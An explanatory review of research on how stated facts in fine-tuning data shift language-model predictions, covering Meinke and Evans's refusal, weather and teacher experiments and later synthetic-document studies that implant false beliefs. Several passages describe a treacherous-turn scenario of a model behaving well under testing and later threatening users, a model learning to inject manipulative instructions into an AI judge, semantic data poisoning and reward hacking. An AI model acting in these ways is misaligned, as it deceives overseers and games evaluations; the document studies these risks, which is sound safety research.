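# How much stated facts in fine-tuning data shift a language model's predictions

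## Background: statements, demonstrations and how a shift in prediction is measured

In fine-tuning, developers take a language model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on a smaller, chosen set. Some of the chosen texts may be examples of the output they want. Others may only state something, for instance that almost all teachers in Italy are women. Training on that sentence makes the model better at reproducing it, as expected. It is less obvious whether the model will also make more of the teachers women when a user asks it for profiles of Italian teachers, and several groups of researchers have measured this since 2023. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) found consistent but mostly small shifts, while later groups that trained models on thousands of documents about a single claim report much larger ones.

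### Statements and demonstrations

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the token "all" scores 1.2 and "the" scores 0.9 after the words "So long and thanks for", and softmax converts these scores into probabilities of 0.44 and 0.33. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Fine-tuning runs the same procedure on new text.

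Fine-tuning on the sentence "Almost all teachers in Italy are women" makes those words more probable in that order, but it does not reward the model for acting on them. A sentence like this, which asserts a fact or rule without showing an example of it, is a declarative statement (Meinke and Evans call it a "description"). A demonstration is a training example in the format of the test, showing an output for the model to imitate. One demonstration in Meinke and Evans's teacher experiment has the prompt "Teacher from Spain:" and continues with "Male, Juan Rodriguez, 35" and a line about his teaching. Training on this example directly changes what the experimenters later measure, which is the model's prediction of the first word after the colon. Textbooks such as Jurafsky and Martin's also use "demonstration" for a worked example in a user's prompt, which does not change the model's weights.

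Fine-tuning a model on a statement about a behaviour does not reliably produce that behaviour. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on sentences about seven invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers in German. They then asked questions addressed to each chatbot and checked whether the model did that chatbot's task. The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, got at most 6% right after training on 300 identical copies of each sentence. It had scored 2% before any fine-tuning, and they attributed the difference to noise. With 300 different wordings instead of identical copies, accuracy rose to 17%. For this reason, Meinke and Evans, a few months later, had GPT-4 write 200 phrasings of each of their statements.

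The paper illustrates the problem with weather reports. A model's training data might include BBC weather reports up to 2023 and scientific papers with sentences such as "global temperatures will increase by 1°C by 2050". If a user asks for BBC reports on London in 2050, the model could reproduce the temperatures of the 2023 reports, with the same average and spread. Or it could keep the BBC format and raise the temperatures, as the scientific papers imply. Both outputs are compatible with the training data, which contain no reports from 2050. With a real model, it would be hard to tell how much the scientific papers had contributed, because nobody can easily remove every remark about the climate from the original training text and retrain the model.

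A model that made its London forecasts warmer would be doing out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts learned in training that do not appear in the prompt, without writing out the steps. Definitions vary somewhat. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a short primer, requires that the conclusion take some non-trivial reasoning. Its example asks who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and the model must answer immediately. The Italian teachers example requires less reasoning, only a single step from a stated fact to a prediction.

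### Two models that differ in their statements

The experiments use a simpler version of the London problem, in which a model can be trained both with and without the statements. For the teacher task, Meinke and Evans generated profiles in which about 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and about 80% of those from African countries were women, or the reverse in half of the experiments. They left a few countries out of the profiles. Suppose Italy is one of them, in a run where European teachers are mostly men. A model fine-tuned on the profiles alone should treat Italy like its neighbours and put the chance of a woman at about 20%. A second copy of the same starting model is fine-tuned on the same profiles plus statements that nearly all Italian teachers are women. Both copies then get the prompt "Teacher from Italy:", and the difference between their probabilities is the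 effect of adding the statements.

Because the profiles include no Italians, the statements conflict only with a pattern that the model has to extend from France and Spain. If the training set also included a few dozen Italian men, the statements would be false about the data, and the experiment would measure how a model resolves a direct contradiction. The choice of baseline matters too. Training on profiles alone changes a model considerably, because it learns both the format and the difference between the continents. A comparison with the original model would wrongly attribute those changes to the statements.

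Berglund and colleagues had already trained a pair of this kind. Only one model's data included the sentences about German-speaking Pangolin, and the two datasets differed by less than 10%. They then trained both models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn a reward, and secretly added a large bonus for replies in German. After 500 training steps, the model trained on the Pangolin sentences replied in German 88% of the time. The other model never learned to earn the bonus. The result shows that statements can determine what a model later learns, but much of the shift towards German came from the reward, so it doesn't measure how much the statements alone had changed the probability of a German reply.

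A statement about Italy is unrealized if the training set contains no Italian profiles. A statement is realized if the training data also includes demonstrations that agree with it, such as a sentence saying that most French teachers are male alongside profiles in which most of them are. From realized statements, the model can learn that statements in this data set predict the profiles, and it might then rely more on the unrealized ones. Berglund and colleagues had used the same method, adding a few extra chatbots for which the model trained on both the description and examples of the task. Meinke and Evans therefore trained one version of each model on demonstrations only, one on demonstrations and unrealized statements, and one on demonstrations and both kinds of statement. They measured the effect only on the items with unrealized statements.

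### The direction-adjusted effect

Meinke and Evans measured the gap between two models mainly in log-odds rather than percentage points. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so a 20% chance of a woman against an 80% chance of a man gives odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about −1.39, and are zero when the two outcomes are equally likely. The unit is the nat, and an increase of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

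Log-odds suit language models because of how softmax works. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each token's score, then divides each result by the sum of the results for all tokens. That sum cancels in a ratio of two probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two scores. In the textbook example above, the scores for "all" and "the" differ by 0.3, and the ratio of their probabilities, 0.44 divided by 0.33, is about e to the power of 0.3. An experimenter can therefore calculate the log-odds from the network's scores without sampling any text.

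This measurement works only if a single token determines the outcome, so the training data must be written to make that true. In the profiles, the gender comes first. Another of the 2023 experiments was about an assistant that refuses to give medical advice. Every helpful answer in the demonstrations began with "Sure" and every refusal with "Sorry", and Meinke and Evans compared the scores of those two tokens directly after the user's question. They call this a proxy. A reply that began with "Sure" and then declined to help would count as helpful.

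The direction-adjusted effect, or DAE, is the change in log-odds that comes from adding the statements, with its sign set by what the statements assert:

DAE = s × (log-odds of the model trained with statements − log-odds of the model trained on demonstrations only)

Both log-odds are for the same outcome, say "Female" against "Male". The value of s is +1 if a country's teachers are mostly women according to the statements, and −1 if they are mostly men. Suppose the statements about Italy raise the probability of "Female" from 20% to 29%. The log-odds rise from −1.39 to about −0.89, so the DAE is about 0.5. Now suppose the model gives "Female" a probability of 80% for Kenya because of the profiles of other African countries, and statements about male teachers lower it to 71%. The log-odds fall by about 0.5 and s is −1, so the DAE is again about 0.5. A negative DAE would mean that the prediction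 had moved against the statements.

The sign also ensures that the average reflects only shifts that follow the content of each country's statements. A model trained with statements has trained on more text than its partner, and the extra text might make it more likely to write "Female" for every country. Meinke and Evans therefore chose two countries from each continent and gave them statements that point in opposite directions. If the extra text raised the log-odds of "Female" by 0.3 everywhere, one country in each pair would show +0.3 and the other −0.3, and the average would be zero.

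The formula for the expected DAE printed in their paper adds up the effects over all items but divides only by the number of runs. With six countries per run, that would give six times the typical effect on one country. But they write that they average the effect across the prompts within each run and treat that average as one data point. This second reading is almost certainly right, because they convert their results directly into the probabilities of a single prediction. For example, they equate a result of 0.34 nats in a weather experiment with a rise in the chance of rain from 20% to 26%, which is the effect of 0.34 nats on one forecast.

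### What half a nat is worth

A shift in nats can be turned back into percentages by multiplying the starting odds by e raised to the power of the shift, then converting the new odds into a probability. A shift of half a nat multiplies the odds by about 1.65. A 20% chance has odds of 0.25, which become 0.41, or about 29%. The same shift can change the probability by a very different amount if the starting probability is different.

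| Probability before | Probability after a shift of 0.5 nats | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1.6% | 0.6 |
| 20% | about 29% | 9 |
| 50% | about 62% | 12 |

The effect of a given shift in nats depends on the starting probability. After a shift of half a nat, an assistant that gives medical advice once in a hundred requests would give it about six more times in a thousand, and few users would notice. The same shift in a model equally likely to describe a teacher as male or female would change the gender in roughly one profile out of eight, which anyone who counted would notice. A rise of ten percentage points takes about 0.4 nats starting from 50%, but about 2.5 nats starting from 1%.

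Calling a shift small therefore requires something to compare it with, such as the gap between following the profiles and following the statements in the teacher task. When the two disagree, a model that followed the profiles perfectly would give the stated gender a probability of 20%, and Meinke and Evans estimate that one that followed the statements would give it roughly 90%. That gap is about 3.6 nats in log-odds. A shift of half a nat from 20% covers about a seventh of it. The same shift raises the probability by about nine percentage points, or about an eighth of the 70-point gap, so the two measures roughly agree here. They differ much more when the starting probability is very low. If the gap ran from 1% to 90%, a half-nat shift from 1% would cover about 7% of it in log-odds but less than 1% in percentage points.

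Log-odds have no finite value at a probability of 0% or 100%. Meinke and Evans had this problem in one variant of the teacher task, where they had to estimate probabilities by sampling 1,000 profiles per country and some countries came out entirely male or entirely female. They capped the estimates at 99.9%, which is sensible, though a different cap would have given a different number of nats. An average shift in nats also doesn't show the probability each item started from, and a result reported as a percentage of answers can't be compared with one in nats unless the percentage before the statements is also known.

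## The finding of small but consistent shifts: refusals, weather and teachers

Meinke and Evans compared pairs of models in three tasks, which involved an assistant that refuses medical questions, weather reports, and profiles of teachers. On average, the predictions moved towards the statements in all three tasks. In the largest model, the shift was 0.58 nats for the refusals, 0.34 for the weather and 0.52 for the teachers. One variant of the weather task showed no effect.

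### Refusing medical advice

The refusal experiment used Llama-2 7B Chat, a model with 7 billion weights that Meta had already trained to hold conversations. Meinke and Evans listed 16 body parts and 16 everyday objects, such as a lamp, a kettle and a bicycle. In their demonstrations, the assistant gives one sentence of advice when a user asks about an object, such as a broken chair, and refuses with a one-sentence apology when the user asks about a body part, such as an infected ear. GPT-4 wrote the questions and the replies. All the training questions follow the same template ("How can I deal with..."), so the model has to distinguish the two groups by topic rather than phrasing. In *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a talk from the same month as the paper, Evans (2023) added that chat models already refuse medical questions to some extent, so this fine-tuning strengthened an existing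 tendency.

For each run, the experimenters randomly removed four body parts and four objects from the demonstrations, leaving 24 items with one demonstration each. They used statements about the eight removed items instead. For two of the body parts, such as toes, the statements were that chatbots should always be ready to answer questions about them, and for the other two, that chatbots should refuse. The four objects were split the same way. None of the statements looked like a chat, and in training each one followed an empty prompt.

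The statements therefore conflicted with the demonstrations (body parts to answer, objects to refuse) for four of the eight items and agreed with them for the other four. The published average covers all eight.

Meinke and Evans repeated the procedure 20 times with new random selections. Each fine-tuning run went through the data once and adjusted all the model's weights. The test questions were about the missing items and included phrasings that were not in the training data, such as "What should I do if my..." followed by a complaint.

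They first checked that the demonstrations alone taught the rule. Models trained only on the demonstrations chose correctly between "Sure" and "Sorry" for 95% of the missing items. The median probability of "Sure" was 89% for objects and 1% for body parts. Without this check, a shift would be hard to interpret, because a model that never learned to refuse would have no pattern for the statements to counteract.

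Adding the statements produced a mean DAE of 0.58 nats (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94). Meinke and Evans equate this with a rise in the chance of "Sure" from 1% to 3%, which overstates the shift. An increase of 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.79, so a 1% chance becomes about 1.8%, and even the top of the interval would raise it only to 2.5%. Going from 1% to 3% takes 1.1 nats, nearly twice what they measured. Rounding may explain the discrepancy, since a chance of 1.45% would be printed as 1% and would rise to about 2.6%, printed as 3%. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that this result alone shows "only a very weak effect that would have little practical consequence".

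A shift of the same number of nats would be easier to notice with objects. If statements in favour of refusing had the average effect on questions about kettles, the chance of a helpful answer would drop from 89% to about 82%. The paper has no separate figures for objects and body parts, so the shift may well have been larger for one than the other.

### Rain in November

The weather experiment is closest to the example of BBC reports for London in 2050, with months in place of years. Meinke and Evans fine-tuned davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, through OpenAI's paid service. The demonstrations were 300 short reports, each starting with "Rainy" or "Sunny" and continuing with a temperature, a humidity and a sentence about the day. The chance of rain used to generate the reports rises in equal steps from 20% in January to 80% in December, but the training reports stop at October. The model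 learned about November and December only from statements, which described one month as almost always rainy and the other as almost always sunny.

Half of the 200 phrasings for each claim affirmed it ("Almost all days in November were sunny"), and half denied the opposite ("Almost no days in November were rainy"). The month's name therefore appeared near "sunny" about as often as near "rainy".

GPT-3 already had associations with November from its original training. To balance them out, Meinke and Evans also trained models on reports in which the year gets sunnier instead of rainier, and they swapped the statements about the two months. They ran each of the four resulting versions of the experiment five times, which gave 20 models with statements and, at two months per model, 40 measurements.

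The models trained only on the reports matched the rising chance of rain from January to October but, slightly unexpectedly, did not continue the rise into November and December. Their predictions instead fell in a straight line from October's level to that of the following January. October's chance of rain in the generating data is about 69%, so this line puts November at about 53% and December at about 36%. The statements therefore did not have to overcome a strong prediction in either month.

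Adding the statements gave a DAE of 0.34 ± 0.17. The paper converts this to a rise from 20% to 26%, but 20% is the level for January, which had no statements. Starting from November's 53%, the same shift gives about 61%, a gain of eight points instead of six.

They also tried a pattern in which the chance of rain alternates between 20% and 80% from one month to the next. The models again reproduced it for the months in the training data and failed to continue it into November and December. The statements had about the same effect as before, 0.33 ± 0.24 over 20 runs.

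The statements had no effect in the experiment with alternating years. The reports carried a year instead of a month, and the models extended the alternation to years outside the training set, apart from erratic predictions around 2020, which Meinke and Evans suspect are related to the end of GPT-3's original training data. The DAE was −0.01 ± 0.22, and 0.00 ± 0.20 when they also added realized statements. Each figure comes from only four runs.

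They call this result surprising and do not explain it. The refusal experiment is evidence against explaining it by the strength of the pattern. The models did have a definite prediction for an unseen year and only a vague one for November, but the assistant's prediction about toes was also very definite, and the statements still shifted it. GPT-3 may connect a statement less easily with a number than with a name, but the paper doesn't test this. Some unevenness may also be normal. *Rewriting History* (2025), a later study of the data used in a model's original training, reports that adding documents about facts consistently helped models learn them, but did not guarantee that they learned any particular one.

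### Teachers in unseen countries

Meinke and Evans designed the teacher task to compare GPT-3 models of several sizes, since the refusal task needs a chat model. To make each of the 300 profiles, they picked Europe or Africa at random, then a country, then a gender with the 80% or 20% chance assigned to that continent. GPT-4 filled in the name, the age and a sentence about the teacher.

Every run had statements about six countries, two each from Europe, Africa and Asia, with opposite statements about the two countries from each continent. The profiles included no Asian teachers, so the model had no pattern from the same continent to follow for the two Asian countries. In Europe and Africa, the statements contradicted the continent's pattern for one country and agreed with it for the other. The average DAE covers all six countries, but only two of them involve the conflict in the Italian example.

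As in the weather experiment, each selection of countries had four versions, with the statements reversed in some and the two continents' genders swapped in others. GPT-3 may already have associated teachers in Kenya with one gender, but that association would raise the result in some versions and lower it in others.

The models trained on profiles alone passed the check. All of them, from the smallest GPT-3 to the larger of two Llama-2 models, roughly reproduced the 80% and 20% shares for countries that were not in the training data.

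For the largest GPT-3, the statements produced an average DAE of 0.52 nats over eight runs, enough to raise a 20% chance of the stated gender to about 30%. For the countries where statements and profiles conflict, the probabilities themselves also moved systematically towards the statements. Meinke and Evans conclude that statements and demonstrations both affect the predictions, and that demonstrations matter more.

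One of the models they tested, the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, had a larger shift of 1.46 nats on the same task. If its shift was as large for the conflicting countries as for the rest, a model that had described 20% of Italian teachers as women would have described 52% of them that way.

### How consistent the shifts are

The averages were positive in nearly every test, but individual runs varied a good deal, and some results came from only a few runs.

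| Task | Model | Runs | DAE in nats, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Llama-2 7B Chat | 20 | 0.58 ± 0.36 |
| Weather, steady trend | GPT-3, 175 billion | 20 | 0.34 ± 0.17 |
| Weather, alternating months | GPT-3, 175 billion | 20 | 0.33 ± 0.24 |
| Weather, alternating years | GPT-3, 175 billion | 4 | −0.01 ± 0.22 |
| Teachers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 8 | 0.52 (no interval printed) |

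For the refusals, Meinke and Evans backed up the interval with a sign test, which counts how many runs shifted in the expected direction and ignores the size of each shift. The test gave p = 0.1%. If the statements had no systematic effect, each run would be equally likely to shift either way, and a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries. The paper doesn't state the count, but 17 positive runs out of 20 would give this p-value, so the average prediction moved against the statements in about three runs.

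An interval of ±0.36 from 20 runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.77 nats between runs, which is larger than the average effect. This is further evidence that someone who fine-tuned a single model on such statements could expect a shift in the right direction, but couldn't count on one.

Meinke and Evans point out that their calculation of the weather interval treats the 40 measurements as independent, although two come from each model, and the four versions of the experiment are a fixed design, not a random sample. How much this matters depends on how the two months' results from one model vary together. If some models generally took up statements more readily than others, their November and December results would both be high, and the 40 measurements would hold less information than 40 independent ones. In the worst case they would be equivalent to only 20 independent measurements,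 which would widen the interval to about ±0.24, but the average of 0.34 would still be clearly above zero.

The teacher results are harder to judge. The paper marks which of the eight-run averages are not statistically significant at the 5% level but gives no intervals for them. It gives intervals only in an appendix, which compares four runs of davinci with four runs of davinci-002, OpenAI's replacement for it. Davinci scored 0.69 ± 0.24 and davinci-002 scored 0.46 ± 0.39. If davinci's four runs are among the eight that average 0.52, the other four averaged only about 0.35.

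Both of those intervals also come from a z-test, which is meant for larger samples. If each run counts as one measurement, a t-test, which accounts for the small number of runs, would make them about 1.6 times as wide. The interval for davinci would still exclude zero, but the one for davinci-002 would not.

The best evidence that the effect is consistent is that all 50 averages in the paper's main table for the teacher task are positive, though the lowest is only 0.02. They cover six models, several variants of the task, and training with and without realized statements. Some of the averages come from testing the same fine-tuned models in a different way, so they are not all independent. But even if only a dozen or so were, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce no negative averages. Some of the variants removed words that the statements share with the profiles, which reduced the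 effect but did not eliminate it.

Meinke and Evans called the effect "clear and systematic" in their NeurIPS abstract, which covers only the weather and teacher results, and "subtle but systematic" in the longer paper. Both descriptions fit, because the shifts are consistent in direction but small.

### What Meinke and Evans made of the result

The paper studies such small shifts mainly because of a scenario from AI safety called the treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well while people are testing it and turns against them once it has the power. Meinke and Evans illustrate it with an invented case. A model's original training data includes documents from 2023 which predict that advanced AIs will stage a coup in 2028. Its developers then fine-tune it on harmless conversations, all dated 2023 or earlier. On 1 January 2028, a user asks for writing advice. The model may remain harmless,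 as in all its fine-tuning conversations, or it may act on the prediction and threaten the user.

The year 2028 has the same role here as toes in the refusal experiment. Neither has demonstrations of its own, and the demonstrations for similar cases suggest one behaviour while a set of statements suggests another. A tester who only looked at earlier dates would see nothing wrong. If the model wrote out its plan before answering, people could read the plan and stop it, but reasoning that happens only in the model's weights and internal computations leaves no such record. The researchers therefore consider out-of-context reasoning the more dangerous kind.

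The effects Meinke and Evans measured are far from this scenario. A shift of 0.58 nats would raise a one-in-a-million chance of a threat to less than two in a million. The experiments also changed only how often the models gave answers already in the demonstrations, such as "Sure" and "Sorry". Meinke and Evans left open whether statements could cause behaviour that appears in no demonstration.

Evans described a first attempt at this in his talk and called the result very preliminary. His group fine-tuned a Llama model on statements that an AI can get a high score from another AI by slipping it a manipulative instruction. They then asked the model to write a film review that would score well with an automatic judge. A model not trained on the statements always wrote an ordinary review. The fine-tuned model tried the manipulation 4% of the time, but never when the prompt named a human judge.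 When the group then trained the model with reinforcement learning, the manipulation earned such large rewards that it soon became the model's dominant behavior. The small initial shift had given the later training something to reinforce, much as the sentences about German-speaking Pangolin had done.

The second concern is fairness. Companies may use language models to assess job applicants, and eventually an applicant will have a combination of background and occupation that did not appear in the model's fine-tuning data. The model could base its assessment on similar applicants or on general claims about the group from its original training. The teacher task is a simplified version of this situation. The size of the shift matters more here than in the coup scenario, because judgements about people often start from odds close to even.

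Meinke and Evans also mention data poisoning, in which an attacker plants texts in a model's training data so that a certain phrase will later trigger bad behaviour. Most such attacks involve a difficult search for texts that will have the intended effect after training. Meinke and Evans speculate that an attacker might be able to skip much of this work by stating in the training data that some other input means the same as the trigger phrase, but they did not test this. In his talk, Evans called the refusal result "semantic data poisoning" because the meaning of the added sentences had influenced the model's behaviour, and he repeated that the effects were "quite small".

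In December 2023 they saw no cause for concern, because the effect did not clearly increase with model size, but they wanted researchers to keep monitoring the ability. That reasoning is reasonable for the coup scenario, which assumes a far more capable model than any they tested. It is weaker for fairness, because a shift of the size they had already measured could affect a close decision.

Weak out-of-context reasoning would also have a practical advantage. When an audience member asked whether speculation about dangerous AI in the training data might cause the behaviour it describes, Evans replied that if models are bad at drawing conclusions from scattered facts, leaving out accounts of AI takeovers might be effective and worth doing, because a model would be unlikely to infer what was missing from the rest of the data.

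## The finding of large shifts from thousands of documents, and its limits

Meinke and Evans trained their models on 200 sentences for each statement. Other researchers have since trained models on tens of thousands of generated articles, reports and textbook passages that all treat a single claim as true. This method is called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). After this training, a model often answers in line with the claim, even if the claim is false and the question doesn't mention it.

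### 40,000 documents about one claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested 24 claims, fine-tuning a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, on each one. To make the training documents, they started with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then listed types of document that might mention the claim, proposed specific documents of each type, wrote them and revised them once. For each claim, this produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total, for around $80.

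The training set also included 40,000 ordinary web pages, and each generated document began with a short tag that the model did not have to learn to predict. Without these two measures, the fine-tuned models mentioned the claim in answers to questions that had little to do with it. That would have distorted the results by making the models seem to apply the claim everywhere.

Nine of the claims, which Slocum and colleagues call "egregious", contradict basic knowledge, for example that gravity weakens with the cube of distance or that the Berlin Wall was a Western fabrication. Five are technical falsehoods that sound plausible, such as that Roman concrete seals its cracks with methane from the air. Another five are false accounts of events that the model's original training data covered. One says that Kansas voters approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections, when in fact they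 rejected it. The remaining five concern events after that data ends. They are weak evidence of a shift because the model often favoured the documents' version before fine-tuning.

### Cakes at 450°F

One of the egregious claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. A model could learn to repeat this claim without using it for anything else, so Slocum and colleagues wrote three tests whose questions don't mention it.

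- In the downstream tasks, the model has to produce something that depends on the claim, such as control software for a smart oven or a web page with a cake recipe.
- Questions about causal implications ask about a direct consequence, for instance what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for high temperatures.
- Fermi estimates are rough calculations from a chain of assumptions. One asks for a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

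A second language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. Across the 24 claims, the fine-tuned models applied the documents' claims in all three tests, though much less reliably in the downstream tasks when the claim was egregious. The cake model did use 450°F in a Fermi estimate, which Anthropic, Claude's developer, published in a summary of the work.

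The paper plots the rate for each claim but states only one in its text. That rate is for the egregious claim that programmers commonly mark code with an "ignore below" comment and reviewers then skip the marked code. On open questions about this practice, 80% of the model's answers fitted the claim.

The same three tests also gave high rates for an unmodified model whose prompt contained a persuasive case for the claim. The experimenters then told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The models trained on documents changed few of their answers, while the prompted models often went back to the truth. The same happened over four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found a similar difference with a much smaller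 model, Qwen3-8B. Copies trained on 10,000 documents about one false claim stuck to it under pressure more often than a model that only had the claim in its prompt, even though the prompted model had been trained to treat such claims as true.

Longer reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on six of the claims and had it reason in writing for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. Its reasoning switched between supporting and contradicting the claim in 10% of cases or fewer. In one answer about cakes, it wrote that 350°F is the common advice but still gave 450°F as its answer.

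Some conditions weakened the effect. The model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Models also dropped the implanted claims much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. This sensitivity to search results is not specific to implanted claims, since a result supporting the false version also led the original model to adopt it.

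*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such tests cannot separate a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing the belief. Slocum and colleagues partly answered this objection by telling an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true. The model did well on direct questions but gave up the claim much more readily when told to examine its reasoning. It also tended to drop the claim where a false answer would cause harm, while the models trained on documents kept to theirs if the claims were reasonably plausible. The distinction matters less for the size of the shift, because a role-played answer is still a changed prediction.

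The scoring rules affect the size of the measured shift. In the Fermi estimates, the judge excluded any answer that showed no sign of either the true or the false claim. In the questions about causal implications, an answer that left out the false claim counted as true. Suppose that 16 out of 100 answers about bakeries mention the false figure of 450°F, four mention the true figure of 350°F and 80 mention neither. The first rule gives a rate of 80% for the false claim and the second gives 16%. Rates from the different tests therefore can't be compared directly, and a high rate in the Fermi estimates does not mean that most of the answers used the false claim.

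### Amount, variety and prior probability

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents to find out how much text was necessary. They found that models typically began to give answers in line with the claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, but they tested no amounts in between. By 10,000 documents, the rate of such answers to direct questions was already high for the more plausible claims, and for egregious claims it kept rising up to 40,000.

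Repeating a smaller set of documents for the same number of training steps worked just as well for plausible claims, but noticeably less well for egregious ones. Cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the rate for the "ignore below" claim from 80% to 50%.

They tested variety separately by keeping the total at 40,000 documents and changing the number of different prompts used to generate them. In the least varied set, all 40,000 texts were paraphrases of the original description. These paraphrases worked about as well as more varied documents when the model was asked about the claim directly, but the more varied documents did much better when the model had to apply the claim. This is relevant to the 2023 experiments, which trained on paraphrases of single sentences and then measured the effect on a different kind of text, such as a teacher's profile.

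The documents had more effect when they stated the claim directly and stayed consistent with the original description. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones made no clear difference, and neither did removing them. Even a notice at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, reduced the effect only for egregious claims.

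The last factor was the probability the model assigned to a claim before training. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option and recorded the log probability of the false one. A curve based on this number alone explained about 60% of the variation between the 24 claims on most of the tests. The model's own 1-to-10 plausibility ratings were a weaker predictor.

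The correlation is with the rate after training, not the change, so it doesn't show that plausible claims move a model further. A claim that the model already favoured would score well even if the documents had no effect. A correlation would also appear if every claim's log-odds shifted by the same amount. A shift of five nats raises a probability of 20% to 97% and a probability of 1% to 60%, but it raises a probability of 0.01% to only 1.5%. The last claim would seem to have barely moved, although its log-odds had shifted as far as the others. Finding out whether the log-odds of egregious claims really shift less would require measuring the same probabilities before and after training.

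### Why the two sets of results have no common scale

The most obvious difference from the 2023 experiments is the amount of text. The table gives a rough estimate, based on 20 tokens for each of Meinke and Evans's sentences. Sentences like "Almost all days in November were sunny" are shorter than that, so the multiples are probably too low.

| Training text for one claim | Approximate tokens | Multiple of the 2023 amount |
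|---|---|---|
| 200 sentences (2023) | 4,000 | 1 |
| 500 documents, the smallest set tested in 2025 | 250,000 | 60 |
| 2,000 to 10,000 documents, where the effect typically appears | 1 to 5 million | 250 to 1,250 |
| 40,000 documents, the standard set | 20 million | 5,000 |

Even the smallest set of documents in the later experiments contained about 60 times as much text as the 200 sentences, and it was usually too small to produce the effect. The small amount of text alone could therefore explain the weak result from the sentences.

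The models in the 2023 experiments were trained on demonstrations, such as profiles of mostly male European teachers, in the same run as the stated facts. Slocum and colleagues included no such demonstrations with their documents, except any cake recipes that happened to be among the web pages. Their documents did have to overcome what the model had learned about cakes in its original training, which probably included a great deal that contradicted the egregious claims. Neither kind of experiment tests whether 40,000 documents about Italian teachers would outweigh 300 conflicting profiles in the same run.

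The documents may also have contained demonstrations of the tasks. A generated cookbook page that gives an oven temperature of 450°F is close to an example of the recipe task. Slocum and colleagues point out that their task prompts, which include tools and detailed requirements, look very different from the training documents. But they also found that plain explanatory text about a claim worked less well than the same number of tokens of documents with a setting and a format. Either the variety of those documents or the examples within them could explain that result.

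The outcomes are also hard to compare, because Meinke and Evans measured the log-odds between two possible next words, while Slocum and colleagues report the share of whole answers that a judge assigned to the false claim. Converting that share into a shift in nats requires the share before training, which is often close to zero. If a model went from 1% to 80%, the log-odds would have risen by about 6 nats. If it started from 0.1%, the rise would be about 8.3 nats, and a few dozen test questions are too few to distinguish these starting points. Even with a reliable starting point, the result would measure a judge's verdicts on long answers, not the probability of a single word.

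A model that switches most of its answers to a claim it previously rejected has clearly shifted by more than half a nat, but these figures are not enough to determine how many times larger the effect is.

These experiments also lack the 2023 design's opposing statements, which cancel out any general drift. There is some evidence that training on false documents causes such a drift. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, another forum post, looked at the probabilities that a model gave to true and false statements. These stayed clustered near 0 and 1 after fine-tuning on neutral dialogues, but their distribution was skewed after fine-tuning on the cake documents.

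Sutradhar and Roger found related damage in their single-claim models. They asked whether 24 real entities and 24 fictional ones, including Hogwarts and names they had made up, were real or fictional, and compared the probability of "real" for the two groups. The fine-tuned models separated fictional entities from real ones less well than the original model, although their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning had not changed measurably. A general drift of this kind could make a model more likely to accept a false option in a multiple-choice question, so some of the measured shift might be unrelated to the content of the documents. It would not, however, make a model write 450°F into a recipe.

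### When documents change opinions but not behaviour

The cake tests involve a fact that the task requires, since a recipe needs an oven temperature. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study listed by the machine-learning conference ICML for 2026, fine-tuned models on documents about broader subjects: factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models expressed different sentiments when asked directly about these subjects, but their behaviour on downstream tasks and their answers to loosely related questions did not change.

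The same study also fine-tuned models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. The effect weakened as the test questions became less related to the conversations, but it still appeared in a downstream task that measured gender bias. The study concludes that preferences stated in conversation carry over into actions more readily than facts from documents do.

This doesn't contradict the results for cakes. A model that has learned a false oven temperature will get the recipe wrong unless it ignores what it learned. But a model that has learned disturbing facts about factory farms can accept all of them and still write a good recipe for roast chicken, because believing them doesn't require it to refuse. To make it refuse, the documents would also have to change what the model treats as a reason for acting. The published abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how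 large a change in behaviour the study could have detected. The study is still a reason not to assume that a large shift on direct questions will show up in a model's work.

### When later training goes the other way

Statements can also affect what a model learns afterwards, as the sentences about German-speaking Pangolin did. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether documents could control what a model learns from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test, for example by ending a program before the checks run. Models that learn to do this in training can start to misbehave in unrelated situations too, as if they had learned that they are systems that cheat. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, a sentence in the training prompt saying that the hack is acceptable prevented this spread.

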